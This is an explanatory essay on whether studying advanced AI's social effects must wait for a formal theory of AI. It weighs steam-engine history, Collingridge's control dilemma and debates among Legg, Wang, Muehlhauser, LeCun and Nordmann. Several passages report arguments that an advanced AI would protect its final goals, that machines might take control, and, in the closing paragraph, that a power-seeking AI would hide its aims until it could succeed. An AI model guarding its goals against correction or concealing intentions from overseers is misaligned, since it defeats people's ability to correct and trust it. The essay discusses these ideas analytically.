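# Whether the study of advanced AI's effects on society should wait for a theory of AI, and what earlier sciences suggest

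## Theory, impact analysis and the question of order

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can usefully study the effects of advanced artificial intelligence on society before there is a theory of how such systems work. Some hold that the theory has to come first, because predictions about a poorly understood machine are little better than guesses. Others would study the consequences early, because institutions adapt slowly and advanced systems may be built before the theory is developed. Similar questions about whether theory should come first arose earlier in nuclear physics, chemistry and biology.

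A *formal theory* is a mathematical account of a class of systems from which one can derive their behaviour, as opposed to rules of thumb or measured trends. The best-known example in AI is AIXI, a description of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. The agent begins with every computable world as a hypothesis and gives simpler worlds more weight. It revises those weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It follows as a theorem that no other agent can expect more reward, averaged over all those worlds with the same weights. Nobody can run AIXI, because it is not computable. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter, concede in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

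Today's neural networks have no comparable theory. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about developing one, but they write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that "no unified scientific framework" yet explains why the networks perform so well. Engineers still train them largely by methods found through trial and error. They do have scaling laws, which are measured curves that relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Simon and colleagues list predicting these trends from first principles as an open problem.

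*Impact analysis* is the systematic study of how a technology would affect people and institutions, whether or not it exists yet. The DeepMind report also includes an example of this, called "Cognitive Industrialization". Genewein and colleagues assume that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold every year. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They infer that the mental work today's models can do would become a commodity, with interchangeable suppliers, and that the effects would reach jobs, education and politics much as those of mechanical industrialisation did. This reasoning relies on a price trend and a historical analogy, not on an explanation of why the models work. It could fail if, for instance, most useful work came to need far larger models. Genewein and colleagues also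 accept that engineers may build superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than large organisations of people, before anyone has unified the theory behind it. Waiting for that theory could therefore mean studying superintelligence's effects on society only after it has been built.

### Four grades of understanding

The phrase "before there is a theory" is vague because it could mean before people know that something is possible, what its limits are, how it works, or how to predict its behaviour quantitatively. People learned these four things about the steam engine in that order, over more than a century.

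Steam engines showed that heat could do work long before there was a good theory of how they did it. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 turned only about half a per cent of its heat into useful work, but anyone could watch it pump water out of a mine. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot complained in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* that the theory of such engines was still "very little understood" and that people improved them "almost by chance".

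Carnot wanted to know whether the improvements had a limit. He reasoned that an engine gets its work from heat passing from a hot body to a cold one. He imagined an ideal engine that could also run backwards, using work to carry the heat back to the hot body. If another engine could get more work from the same heat between the same two temperatures, it could drive the ideal engine in reverse. Each cycle would return all the heat to the hot body and leave some work over, produced from nothing. Carnot considered this absurd, so he concluded that no engine working between those temperatures could get more work from the same heat than the reversible one, whether it ran on steam, alcohol vapour or air.

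Carnot knew this limit even though he was wrong about the mechanism. He thought heat was caloric, a weightless fluid that an engine passes along without using any up. Heat is a form of energy, and an engine uses up part of it. The limit still held after this correction, and *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) describes how the German physicist Rudolf Clausius kept Carnot's principle and used it to define entropy and state the second law of thermodynamics.

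Once physicists had an absolute scale of temperature, they could calculate the largest fraction of heat that any engine can turn into work. It is 1 − T(cold)/T(hot), with both temperatures in kelvin. For a boiler at 150 °C (423 kelvin) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 kelvin), the limit is 26 per cent. A real engine does worse, and predicting how much worse also requires knowledge of friction, leaks and lost heat. Carnot had already written that a complete theory would make known "beforehand all the effects of heat" on any body. That is roughly what people in the AI debate mean when they ask for a formal theory.

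Carnot's book opens with mines, ironworks and steamships, and with the remark that heat engines "seem destined to produce a great revolution in the civilized world". This impact analysis comes a few pages before the physics. It was fairly safe, since steam engines had been in use for a century and Carnot could look at England to see their effects.

Knowledge of AI is uneven across the four grades. The human brain shows that general intelligence can exist in a physical system. Physics and the theory of computation set some limits, although Genewein and colleagues admit that these do not show whether a particular feat, such as "curing" ageing, is achievable. Researchers understand parts of the mechanism, and their predictions rest mostly on trends that hold over a limited range.

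### Discussing, researching and acting

People who say it is too early to worry about a technology may mean that it is too early to talk about its consequences, to pay people to study them, or to pass laws. These activities require different amounts of knowledge because a mistake would do a different amount of harm in each case.

Discussing a possible effect of AI takes little effort and commits nobody to act, so the mere possibility is reason enough to begin. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical study of whether machines might design ever more intelligent machines, argued that "even a small chance" of such an event was reason to think about what forms it might take. Discussion can still go wrong, by using up attention or by discrediting a subject before anyone has studied it carefully, but people can drop a bad idea with little loss.

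Research takes money and years of people's careers, so a funder has to pick questions that later discoveries will not make pointless. Knowing the limits helps by ruling things out, and some idea of the mechanism helps more. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, the introduction to a volume from an Oxford conference, Müller (2014) argued that even a small risk can justify research. If the stakes are as high as human extinction, a 3 per cent possibility is enough to motivate the research, just as a 3 per cent chance of a crash is enough to make a passenger leave the plane. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because leaving the plane removes the danger, whereas research does so only if it finds something true that people can use. Müller doubted this a few pages later, asking whether rigorous work was possible on "something about which we know very little". The case for funding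 therefore needs estimates of both the risk and whether research done now would help.

Rules and restraints bind people who disagree with them, and they can be hard to undo. A law also has to say which systems it covers and what counts as a breach. Simon and colleagues argue that this calls for theory, because it is hard to regulate a technology "that we cannot clearly describe". But a rule seldom needs a complete theory. A steam boiler inspector has to know roughly when iron plates burst, but does not need to know Carnot's limit. Waiting could also make AI harder to steer, if David Collingridge was right that a technology is easiest to steer when its effects are least known (the *control dilemma*).

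One can consistently favour open discussion, research on a few selected questions and no new rules for now. One can also consistently favour temporary restraint, on the ground that people who do not know what a machine can do should go slowly with it. On that reasoning, action needs less understanding than research does, whereas the usual view is that it needs more.

### Three views of the order

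The *theory-first view* is that impact analysis is unreliable or wasteful until there is a sound theory of the technology. On this view, people worried about the consequences would do best to work on the theory or wait for others to develop it.

The *early-analysis view* is that impact analysis should begin before the theory is complete. Its supporters think that analysts can already draw some useful conclusions from what is possible, what the limits are and where trends are heading, and that institutions need years to act on those conclusions.

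The *parallel view* is that theory and impact analysis should proceed together, with each used to correct the other. Theorists may prove that a feared effect cannot happen, and they may use feared effects to decide which property of the system most needs explaining.

Much of the disagreement is about how well early conclusions hold up once there is a theory. Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines remained valid after physicists abandoned the caloric theory of heat, but one example cannot show that this is usual.

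This question is easy to confuse with the dispute over whether research on making AI safe should come before research on making it more capable. That dispute is about what engineers should build and when. For example, in a paper that Müller summarises, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro called for formal methods that prove a system safe. Someone who agrees will want more theory before more capability, but may still think that economists should study mass unemployment now, or that they should wait. Someone who would leave capability research unrestricted can also want economists to start now.

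### How the question arose

People wrote about the consequences of intelligent machines long before anyone had a theory of such machines. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace the idea of machines that reproduce and evolve to the 1860s, just after Darwin published *The Origin of Species*. In 1863 the English author Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had. Butler thought humans were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He went straight from discussing this prospect to calling for "war to the death" against machines, with no research in between. Lukeprog (2012) reprints the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI risk.

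Two years later Butler described machines as extensions of the human body that could improve the species. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), they had become parasites, living off people's preference for material comfort. He based all three positions on one analogy with natural selection, without explaining how a machine might think, which is a fair point for the theory-first side. Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, came closest to proposing a mechanism. In about 1867 he described to a Cambridge debating club a machine of wheels joined by bands. The bands tightened whenever two wheels moved together, so that the machine would learn associations. The machine might also make slightly varied copies of itself, on which natural selection could then act. Marshall's paper did not appear in the scientific literature until 1994.

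By the time digital computers appeared, there was a mathematical theory of computation, much of it Alan Turing's, but hardly any theory of learning or thought. Turing still considered where thinking machines might lead. In a 1951 talk quoted by lukeprog, he expected them to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and, at some stage, to take control. According to Bynum in *Norbert Wiener’s Vision*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, began writing and lecturing on the social effects of computers soon after the Second World War.

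In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) addressed the lack of theory more directly than the others did, pointing out that a complete theory exists for noughts and crosses but not for draughts, chess, war or business. Even without such a theory, a program that learned draughts could beat the person who had written it after 10 to 20 hours of training and play. Wiener concluded that people might come to understand such a machine only after it had finished its task, too late to stop it, and that human understanding should therefore develop "pari passu", at an equal pace, with the machine's performance. This is close to the parallel view, although Wiener paired understanding with performance rather than theory with the study of effects. Wiener also treated ignorance as a reason to look at consequences early.

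The statistician I. J. Good made the subject's central argument. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people in all such activities could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good believed that building the first one would require a better understanding of the brain or of thought. He also guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry and that theory would only partly explain its behaviour. His guess about circuitry has held up better than his belief about the need for understanding. By 1970 he was asking for an association to consider the matter and hoping for a thorough discussion of implications and safeguards by 1980.

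The academic discussion that Good wanted was slow to come. Chalmers set out Good's argument as numbered premises, so that critics would have to say which one they rejected. Suppose the first machine more intelligent than any human exceeds its maker's intelligence by an amount δ. The crucial premise is that this machine and each of its successors can build another at least δ more intelligent than itself. This premise rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis may be false. If a 10 per cent gain leads to only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence rises by only about 21 per cent in total, even over endless generations. Measurement is also a difficulty, because an explosion on one scale of intelligence can disappear on another,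 such as a logarithmic one.

Chalmers offered a way to argue for an intelligence explosion without defining intelligence. Suppose some capacity G, such as programming skill, grows along with the ability to build systems that have more of it. Suppose also that another capacity H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rises when G does. If people can build machines that exceed them in G, then G explodes and H rises too. Whether H really does rise with G is a factual question for each H. Chalmers found this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

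Hutter took the opposite course in "Can Intelligence Explode?" (2012), a reply to Chalmers, and asked what intelligence would have to be for the question to make sense. Speed had to come out first. If a simulated society and everyone in it ran faster and faster, its members might notice only that the physical world outside was slowing down, and none of them need be any cleverer. For intelligence proper Hutter could draw on a measure that he and Shane Legg had published in 2007:

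Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, μ runs over all computable environments, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, and V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect there. An agent scores highly by doing well in many environments, and simple ones count for more. AIXI has the highest possible score, so intelligence has a ceiling on this measure. How much this settles is debatable, because the weights depend on the choice of reference machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites later proofs, some by Hutter, that AIXI may never learn to act optimally if its starting weights are badly chosen. The existence of a ceiling also doesn't show how far below it the machines people can build will lie, which matters more for their effects on society. Others put the question of order directly to people who worked on the theory, in written exchanges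 with Legg in 2011 and with the AI researcher Pei Wang in 2012.

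## The argument for waiting until there is a theory

In 2011 an interviewer asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, whether researchers should learn how to make AI provably safe before trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Legg, whose 2008 doctoral thesis was about superintelligent machines, called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He said researchers did not agree on what intelligence was, how to measure it or how a human-level machine would work, so they hardly knew what they would be making safe. He thought people could usefully address some theoretical issues, but that any abstract analysis would be very shaky without a "concrete and grounded understanding of AGI".

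The full argument for waiting has four premises:

1. Conclusions about a technology's effects depend on what kind of system people build.
2. Only technical research can settle what kind that will be.
3. Analysis done earlier will therefore describe the wrong object.
4. Such analysis also has costs of its own.

Someone who accepts all four should not study the social effects of AI until the technical work is done. Few people hold that view. Legg was talking about safety engineering, which requires knowing much more about a machine than forecasting its effect on wages does. In the same interview, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century and wanted "much more" money spent on reducing it.

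### How far the effects depend on the design

Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, pressed the point about design hardest. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AGI safety non-profit, proposed speeding up safety research and slowing down capability research so that the first superhuman AGI would be safe. Wang answered that the proposal assumed a particular kind of AGI, and that nobody would ever build that kind.

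Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited computing power, is not intelligent by this definition. Wang was developing NARS, a reasoning system that has to work with limited knowledge and resources, and he thought hardly anything Muehlhauser had written about AIXI applied to NARS.

Muehlhauser replied that his notion of AGI was broader and included Wang's. He counted a machine as intelligent if it used resources efficiently to achieve its goals, however it worked inside, and asked whether Wang really believed that no machine could do this better than people. He also argued that machines of very different designs would pursue some of the same intermediate goals (convergent instrumental goals). Wang objected that so broad a notion might cover too many designs to support any useful conclusion. He added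 that an adaptive system's goals change with its experience, so nobody could infer its later goals from its first ones.

Muehlhauser agreed that the intermediate goals would change. But he expected an advanced system to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He thought people could therefore predict the outcome such a machine would bring about, though not its every move, and that they could be more confident the more knowledge and resources it had. For example, a machine whose only final goal was to finish the video game Super Mario Bros within 30 minutes would very probably do so.

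Wang had the stronger argument about motives. Muehlhauser's prediction works only for a machine with fixed final goals, and the two disagreed about whether an AGI would have them. But many social effects depend much less on motives. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with Google's James Manyika, the computer scientist Yann LeCun makes a useful comparison with the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. The law gives the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and amount, without the position and speed of every molecule. It assumes that the molecules rarely collide, so people have to know something about gases to know when to trust it.

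Economists can similarly study AI's effects without modelling how it works internally. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, analyse AI by what it can do inside organisations. As Imas summarises the work, they define levels of AI by their effects on the economy and distinguish competence at individual skills, such as coding, from coordination, the ability of AI agents to work together. They expect AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. With good enough coordination, firms could also grow beyond the size at which they now become too hard to manage. These conclusions do not depend on whether the agents resemble AIXI or NARS, but they do depend on a model of how firms compete, which could be wrong for reasons unrelated to AI.

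Legg, a co-author of this analysis, helped to launch the DeepMind Institute in September 2026. Its founders write that "we urgently need interdisciplinary thinking" about what AGI will mean for humanity. Legg need not have changed his mind. In 2011 he gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2028, which was then 17 years away. That date is now close, and researchers have working systems to study.

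### What only technical research can settle

Wang's other main argument was that people could not make an AGI safe before they knew how to build one. Wang called success without that knowledge "very unlikely" on 10 April 2012, and two days later saw "no chance" of it, because a machine's good conduct would come more from education than from design. Engineers could not design a machine that would always behave well, just as parents cannot arrange to have a baby who will never become a criminal. They would have to teach it, which would require understanding how it learned. Wang expected researchers to find out most of this by working with "baby AGIs", as many parents learn by raising children.

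Muehlhauser was not sure that he and Wang disagreed about education. The most promising approach he knew of was a machine that would learn human values and then work out what people would want if they knew more. Wang also objected that people rarely agree on what they want, and that a machine with perfectly good goals could still do harm out of ignorance in a new situation. He thought that "friendly AI", the approach to safety advocated by Muehlhauser's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, had serious conceptual problems. Muehlhauser granted that it looked impossible and might be incoherent, but wrote that hard problems often look that way before someone has the key insight. He wanted research on it because it might be the only way to secure a good future.

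His most direct answer was that people could work on most of the open problems in AI safety without knowing how to build an AGI. Engineers cannot tell a machine to do what humans want partly because nobody knows what humans want, and philosophers and computer scientists could already work on that question. Wang ended the exchange the next day without responding to this point.

Later work partly supports Muehlhauser. In 2017 six researchers, including Legg, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short clips showed the better behaviour. AI companies later used the same method to shape language models. Researchers could therefore use small systems to study the problem of learning what people want, years before anyone had a general system. But they made progress by experimenting with working programs, much as Wang had expected.

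Technical research can also be dangerous. When Wang wrote that greater safety could come only from more research on all related topics, Muehlhauser asked whether this was true of every subject, and whether scientists should try to make the virologist Ron Fouchier's altered H5N1 bird flu virus even deadlier. Wang replied that nobody yet had the evidence or arguments to ask AI researchers to slow down. One reader of the dialogue pointed out that being unable to make an AGI safe in advance is a reason not to fund safety research now, but doesn't justify continuing to build AGI.

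LeCun has made the same argument as Wang with an engineering comparison. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, quotes him as comparing worry about superhuman AI with worry about the safety of turbojets in 1920, and as saying that discussion was premature until there was a "semi credible design". In a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that engineers had not begun to solve the safety problem because they had no good design for a superintelligent system. He added that airliners became safe through decades of refinement. The magazine's editors attached a note that thousands of passengers had died during those decades.

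Nobody in 1920 could have worked out where a jet engine's turbine blade would crack. But in 1919 governments had signed a convention in Paris that recognised each state's sovereignty over its airspace and required aircraft on international flights to carry certificates of airworthiness. Both rules still apply to jets, under a later treaty. To write them, the diplomats only had to know that aircraft cross borders and sometimes crash. The comparison therefore supports waiting to do the detailed safety engineering, but it gives little reason to delay thinking about law.

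LeCun does not follow the rule either. In the TIME interview, he also said that superintelligent systems could be made safe by hard-wiring objectives they could not violate, and he denied that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. Both claims are about machines that, by his own account, nobody has designed. They may be true, but if it is too early to say that such machines will be dangerous, it is too early to make these claims as well.

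José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who studies how to measure intelligence in people, animals and machines, argued in 2017 that nobody can make much progress on the dangers of superintelligence without an effective way to measure intelligence. He regards intelligence as a collection of behavioural features with no gold standard, so calling a machine "human-level" leaves open which abilities it has. Someone who worried only about machines becoming too clever would miss the danger of an autonomous system that has too little intelligence to foresee the consequences of its actions or recognise when someone is manipulating it.

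Requiring measurement is less demanding than requiring a formal theory, and it is reasonable for any claim about how large a risk is. Measurement is less clearly necessary for identifying risks. Carnot found the limit on heat engines before anyone could calculate it, and Hernández-Orallo concluded, without the instruments he was asking for, that an unequal distribution of intelligence might matter more than the total amount. Impact analysis can also show people what to measure. Imas writes that the visible transformation of the economy may come from better coordination among AI agents, which most benchmarks do not yet track. This fits the view that impact analysis and theory should develop in parallel better than the view that impact analysis should wait.

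Technical research alone does not determine what people build. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun complains that many people in AI believe they already have the right approach and need only scale it up, whereas he thinks several conceptual breakthroughs are still missing. If he is right, much of the industry's money is going into one kind of system partly because of fashion and competition, and economists and political scientists can study those causes now.

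### Whether early analysis describes the wrong object

Even if the effects depend on a design that nobody knows yet, an early analysis will not necessarily be about the wrong thing. Suppose there are five equally likely designs. An analyst who picks one and works out its effects in detail has a four in five chance of having picked the wrong design. A conclusion that holds for four of the five has only a one in five chance of being wrong, though it will probably be less detailed.

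*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, takes the broader approach by assessing 24 policies on work, welfare and taxation across possible futures ranging from mild disruption of the labour market to an economy that hardly needs human labour. It recommends a "least regret" strategy based on a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income falls below a set level. The recommendation requires no guess about how AGI will work, but it depends on whether the range of futures includes the real one. It also relies on an automated evaluation by AI agents, which is weaker evidence than a trial of the policies.

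Early writers on AI did confuse different objects. Eden (2016) recalls in *The Singularity Controversy* that in 2009 it was still unclear what the arguments were for a technological singularity, a sudden break in history caused by superintelligence. Some writers expected it to come from superintelligent machines, and others from people who had enhanced their own intelligence. Someone could therefore answer a warning about the machines with an argument about the people. Eden and colleagues addressed the confusion without waiting for a theory of intelligence, by inviting experts with opposing views to write essays and printing a critic's rebuttal after each one.

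Sceptics have also been wrong about what kind of AI would be built. In *Apocalyptomania*, a blog post against fear of an AI apocalypse, the philosopher Don Howard extrapolated from the specialised programs of the time. He saw no cost advantage in universal AI and no reason to expect future systems to be less specialised. Companies have since used general-purpose language models for tasks as different as coding and translation.

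The 2012 dialogue is a good test because the most capable AI systems today are neither NARS nor an approximation of AIXI. They are neural networks, and much of their behavior comes from training. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun describes two of the training methods. In one, people rate a model's outputs, and engineers adjust the model's parameters to make good outputs more likely. In the other, experts write answers to questions, and engineers train the model on them. Two models of the same design can behave very differently, as Wang said they would. Wang was also right that no education covers everything. LeCun points to a "long tail" of questions missing from the training, on which a system that had seemed very clever produces nonsense.

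Wang might not accept this as education, though. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang's online book, contrasts education with repeatedly imposing desired inputs and outputs on a system until it fits them, which is close to how engineers train language models. Design and education have also become harder to separate, because engineers design the training by choosing the examples, the raters and the standard for a good answer. The book also mentions an important difference from children, which is that engineers can copy what one machine has learned into another. A fault in a model's training therefore goes into every copy, rather than harming only one individual as a bad upbringing does.

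Theory-first supporters can fairly say that nobody in 2012 could have worked out the details of training a language model to behave well, and that Muehlhauser's machine with a single final goal poorly describes today's models. Supporters of early analysis can reply that the dialogue's more general concerns have lasted, such as the difficulty of saying what people want and the danger of failure in unfamiliar situations. They can add that Wang expected understanding to come before successful teaching, but engineers trained these models and released them to the public without the scientific framework that Simon and colleagues are still looking for. Researchers who waited for that framework would not yet have begun studying the models' effects on society.

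*Bounded Alignment* (2025) takes a position related to Wang's. It argues that expectations about the safety of AGI should draw much more on the intelligence of animals, especially humans, because theirs is the only general intelligence that exists. It also holds that this more realistic view would lead to better policy. Psychologists and biologists can supply some of the theory the paper calls for before anyone builds an AGI. Wang did not want researchers to ignore AI's effects on society, and wrote in an online book that they have a responsibility to anticipate the social consequences of their work carefully.

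### What early analysis costs

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the best-known case that premature analysis does harm. He wrote mainly about technologies that might one day give people new senses, greater mental powers or endless life, but he also criticised claims about AI and molecular manufacturing. He described arguments that begin with "if" and a remote possibility and end with "then" and a consequence that demands attention now, which leads people to treat the possibility as though it were on its way.

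One of his examples concerns ageing. If people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. This turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. That claim does not follow, because it leaves out the question of whether the research can succeed.

Nordmann objected that this pattern passes off speculation as foresight, uses up scarce ethical concern on things that may never happen, and raises questions that make no sense, since people cannot really imagine being something other than what they are. He wanted the burden of proof to stay with those who ask for attention. He noted that with global warming, the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible. He also objected to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that people ought to consider the possibility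 of human-level AI because it might well exist by 2050. To Nordmann, this amounted to saying that anything not certainly impossible deserves serious attention. *Against nanoethics*, a blog report of his views, quotes his complaint that a citizen is "overtaxed" by having to prepare for everything that the laws of nature allow.

Another of Nordmann's examples can now be tested. Patients with brain implants could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. The draft minutes of a workshop projected that, at a similar rate of progress, they might communicate at close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from spelling by concentration to the transmission of thoughts. The projected date was wrong, but in 2023 a Stanford University team decoded a paralysed woman's attempts to speak at 62 words a minute,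 more than a third of the speed of ordinary conversation. The implant picked up signals for moving the mouth, so Nordmann's doubts about reading thoughts still stand. Even so, someone who followed his advice and ignored the projection would have been less well prepared than someone who believed it and allowed a few extra years.

There is some evidence that speculation has crowded out other work. Schick (2014), in *Lessons for the Future?*, found that after more than a decade of debate about enhancing human beings, few of the technologies had developed far enough to raise the ethical questions being debated. According to Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, Nordmann and Arie Rip complained in 2009 that work on mind-reading devices displaced work on gradual developments that mattered more. Sven Ove Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, accepts extreme examples as tests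 of basic moral principles that are supposed to hold in extreme cases. But he warns that in applied ethics such examples can do harm by diverting attention from urgent issues. However, technologies that have not arrived after a decade may still arrive, and none of these writers measures how much useful work the speculation displaced.

Howard makes a similar complaint about AI. If someone assigns an infinite loss to human extinction, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite, and it outweighs every ordinary concern. This is a good objection to using infinite values, but it does not apply to someone who puts the loss at eight billion lives and tries to estimate the probability.

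The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the worry about speculation was a distraction. She argued that ethicists should work on whatever does most to promote what is valuable, whether the issue is present or remote. If they refused to consider speculative scenarios, she said, science would go ahead without ethical guidance, and some of the most important projects in ethics would be impossible. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also supports preparing for an unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a billion people is an expected loss of a million lives, ten times as many as a certain disaster that kills 100,000.

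The weak point of this reply is the probability. If the true chance is one in a million, the expected loss is only 1,000 lives and the certain disaster should come first. Nordmann's complaint was that the "if" and "then" pattern makes remote events seem likelier than anyone has reason to believe. Roache set this aside because it makes no compelling case against speculation by itself. She was right about that, since the remedy for an inflated probability is a better estimate. But her method depends on such estimates, and for AI they were very poor. Asked in 2011 about the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, Legg answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and doubted that anybody had a good figure.

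Diane Michelfelder's *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (2011) defends speculation without relying on probabilities. Drawing mainly on information technology, Michelfelder argues that speculation can bring out neglected values, give people new ways to frame an issue and let them ask questions that nobody would otherwise raise. Nordmann himself had no objection to imaginary cases that help people think about themselves, as long as nobody mistook them for forecasts. He also recommended "vision assessment", which means asking how credible a promised technology is, whether it would solve an acknowledged problem and why anyone should want it.

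Nordmann also suggested that an extrapolation is reasonable if it underwrites research that somebody is already funding. AGI passes this test now, whether or not it did in 2007. Companies are spending heavily to build it, and *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) describes even the period after AGI as moving from a subject of philosophical speculation to one of experiment and governance. Nordmann's criticism still applies to scenarios that rest on a chain of unlikely steps, but it is no longer a reason to put off studying the effects of AGI in general. His own questions about who is funding a technology, and why, can be answered without a theory of how it works.

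## The argument for starting before there is a theory

Shane Legg made the case for an early start in his 2008 doctoral thesis. Most of the thesis is mathematics, much of it about AIXI, but near the end he asked whether building intelligent machines was a good idea. He accepted that such machines might never exist. But if they would change society profoundly, and there was even a small chance of them appearing in the foreseeable future, he thought people should prepare in advance. He argued that once the machines seemed very likely to arrive soon, it would be too late to think the issues through. He pointed out that people had argued for centuries over gender and racial equality, which now seem obvious. His doubts in 2011 were about making an unknown machine safe, so they are consistent with this argument.

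Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, gave two reasons to study the safety of AGI before anyone knows whether it will exist. The pragmatic reason is that people take precautions even against unlikely catastrophes. A city may put up earthquake-resistant buildings, for example, when an earthquake is fairly unlikely. The scientific reason is that future AGIs are interesting to theorists, and that how people could control machines more intelligent than themselves is worth thinking about anyway. Curiosity can justify the work of a few theorists, but hardly a large programme of research on jobs and law, so most of the case rests on the pragmatic reason. The earthquake comparison makes taking precautions look easier than it is, because engineers already know how to build for earthquakes.

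The full argument for starting early has four premises:

1. Institutions and safeguards take years to build.
2. The technology may arrive before its theory does.
3. Some of its effects cannot be undone.
4. Early analysis can change what researchers work on.

If institutions are slow and a theory of AI comes late, people who wait for the theory will be unprepared for AI's effects on society. Being unprepared matters most if those effects include permanent damage, but it is a reason to study the effects now only if studying them can improve the outcome.

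### Whether institutions need years

The best-known argument about timing comes from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Collingridge argued that while a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains one of his examples, the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution they would cause. By the time the pollution was obvious, change was difficult.

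Collingridge thought that technologies become entrenched because other technologies come to depend on them, so that changing one means changing many. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes other obstacles to change he identified. Competitors may all try to perfect the same design instead of looking for alternatives, and experts may defend a technology they are committed to. Large projects that need a lot of capital and special infrastructure are also slow to correct.

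Legislation is slow too. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators added them during the debate. The early draft partly addressed the wrong thing, as supporters of waiting for a theory would expect, but starting in 2021 gave legislators a text to amend.

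Collingridge thought early predictions of a technology's effects were hopeless. Rather than urge people to predict better, he recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it at little cost. Croy objected that this advice depends on the predictions that Collingridge had ruled out. Flexibility costs money, and nobody can tell how much to buy without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution they did not foresee.

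Croy's solution was to treat prediction as a matter of degree. The electric car was a new technology in 1990, but people could forecast its effects much more accurately than people in 1908 could forecast the effects of the car. When people know very little, they should develop several alternatives, including some that are easy to correct, and narrow them down as they learn more. On this view, early analysis is useful partly because it helps show how much anyone can predict.

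The other half of Collingridge's dilemma, that mature technologies are hard to change, is also overstated. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up, but did later bring the pollution under control. New cars in the United States now emit about 99 per cent less of the common exhaust pollutants than those of 1970, so Collingridge was wrong about the pollution. However, engineers achieved this largely by improving engines and fuel and treating the exhaust. He had a point about dependence, because people still rely on cars, and the roads and suburbs built around them are still there.

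The article also explains why some risks are easier to control than others. Regulators do well when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant. They can also do well with poorly understood risks if a few competent organisations run the dangerous equipment, as in civil aviation. But the article lists AI among the weakly defined technologies, where one name covers so many activities that a rule can easily apply to the wrong ones. AI is a mixed case, because only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, but huge numbers of people use them. The first premise still holds in a weaker form. Institutions do take years, but acting late is often expensive rather than useless.

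Dileep George, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind who previously co-founded two brain-inspired AI companies, is more optimistic. In a podcast interview, he suggested that if AI causes problems as it gradually develops, people will notice them and adapt. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, wrote a long reply in 2024. Both expect the most powerful AI to come from something like the learning algorithm of the human cortex rather than from language models, and neither was enthusiastic about regulating large training runs.

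Byrnes argued that gradual development can still leave people little time. Hardly anyone pays attention to a new algorithm until it works very well, and he noted that few researchers, let alone politicians, were following George's work. Byrnes thought the important period, between the algorithm attracting wide attention and becoming dangerous, might last a couple of years or no time at all. Companies already have the chips, software and engineers to scale up a better algorithm quickly. There might be no small warnings either. People planning a coup usually wait until they expect to succeed, and a capable AI seeking power would have the same reason to behave well until then.

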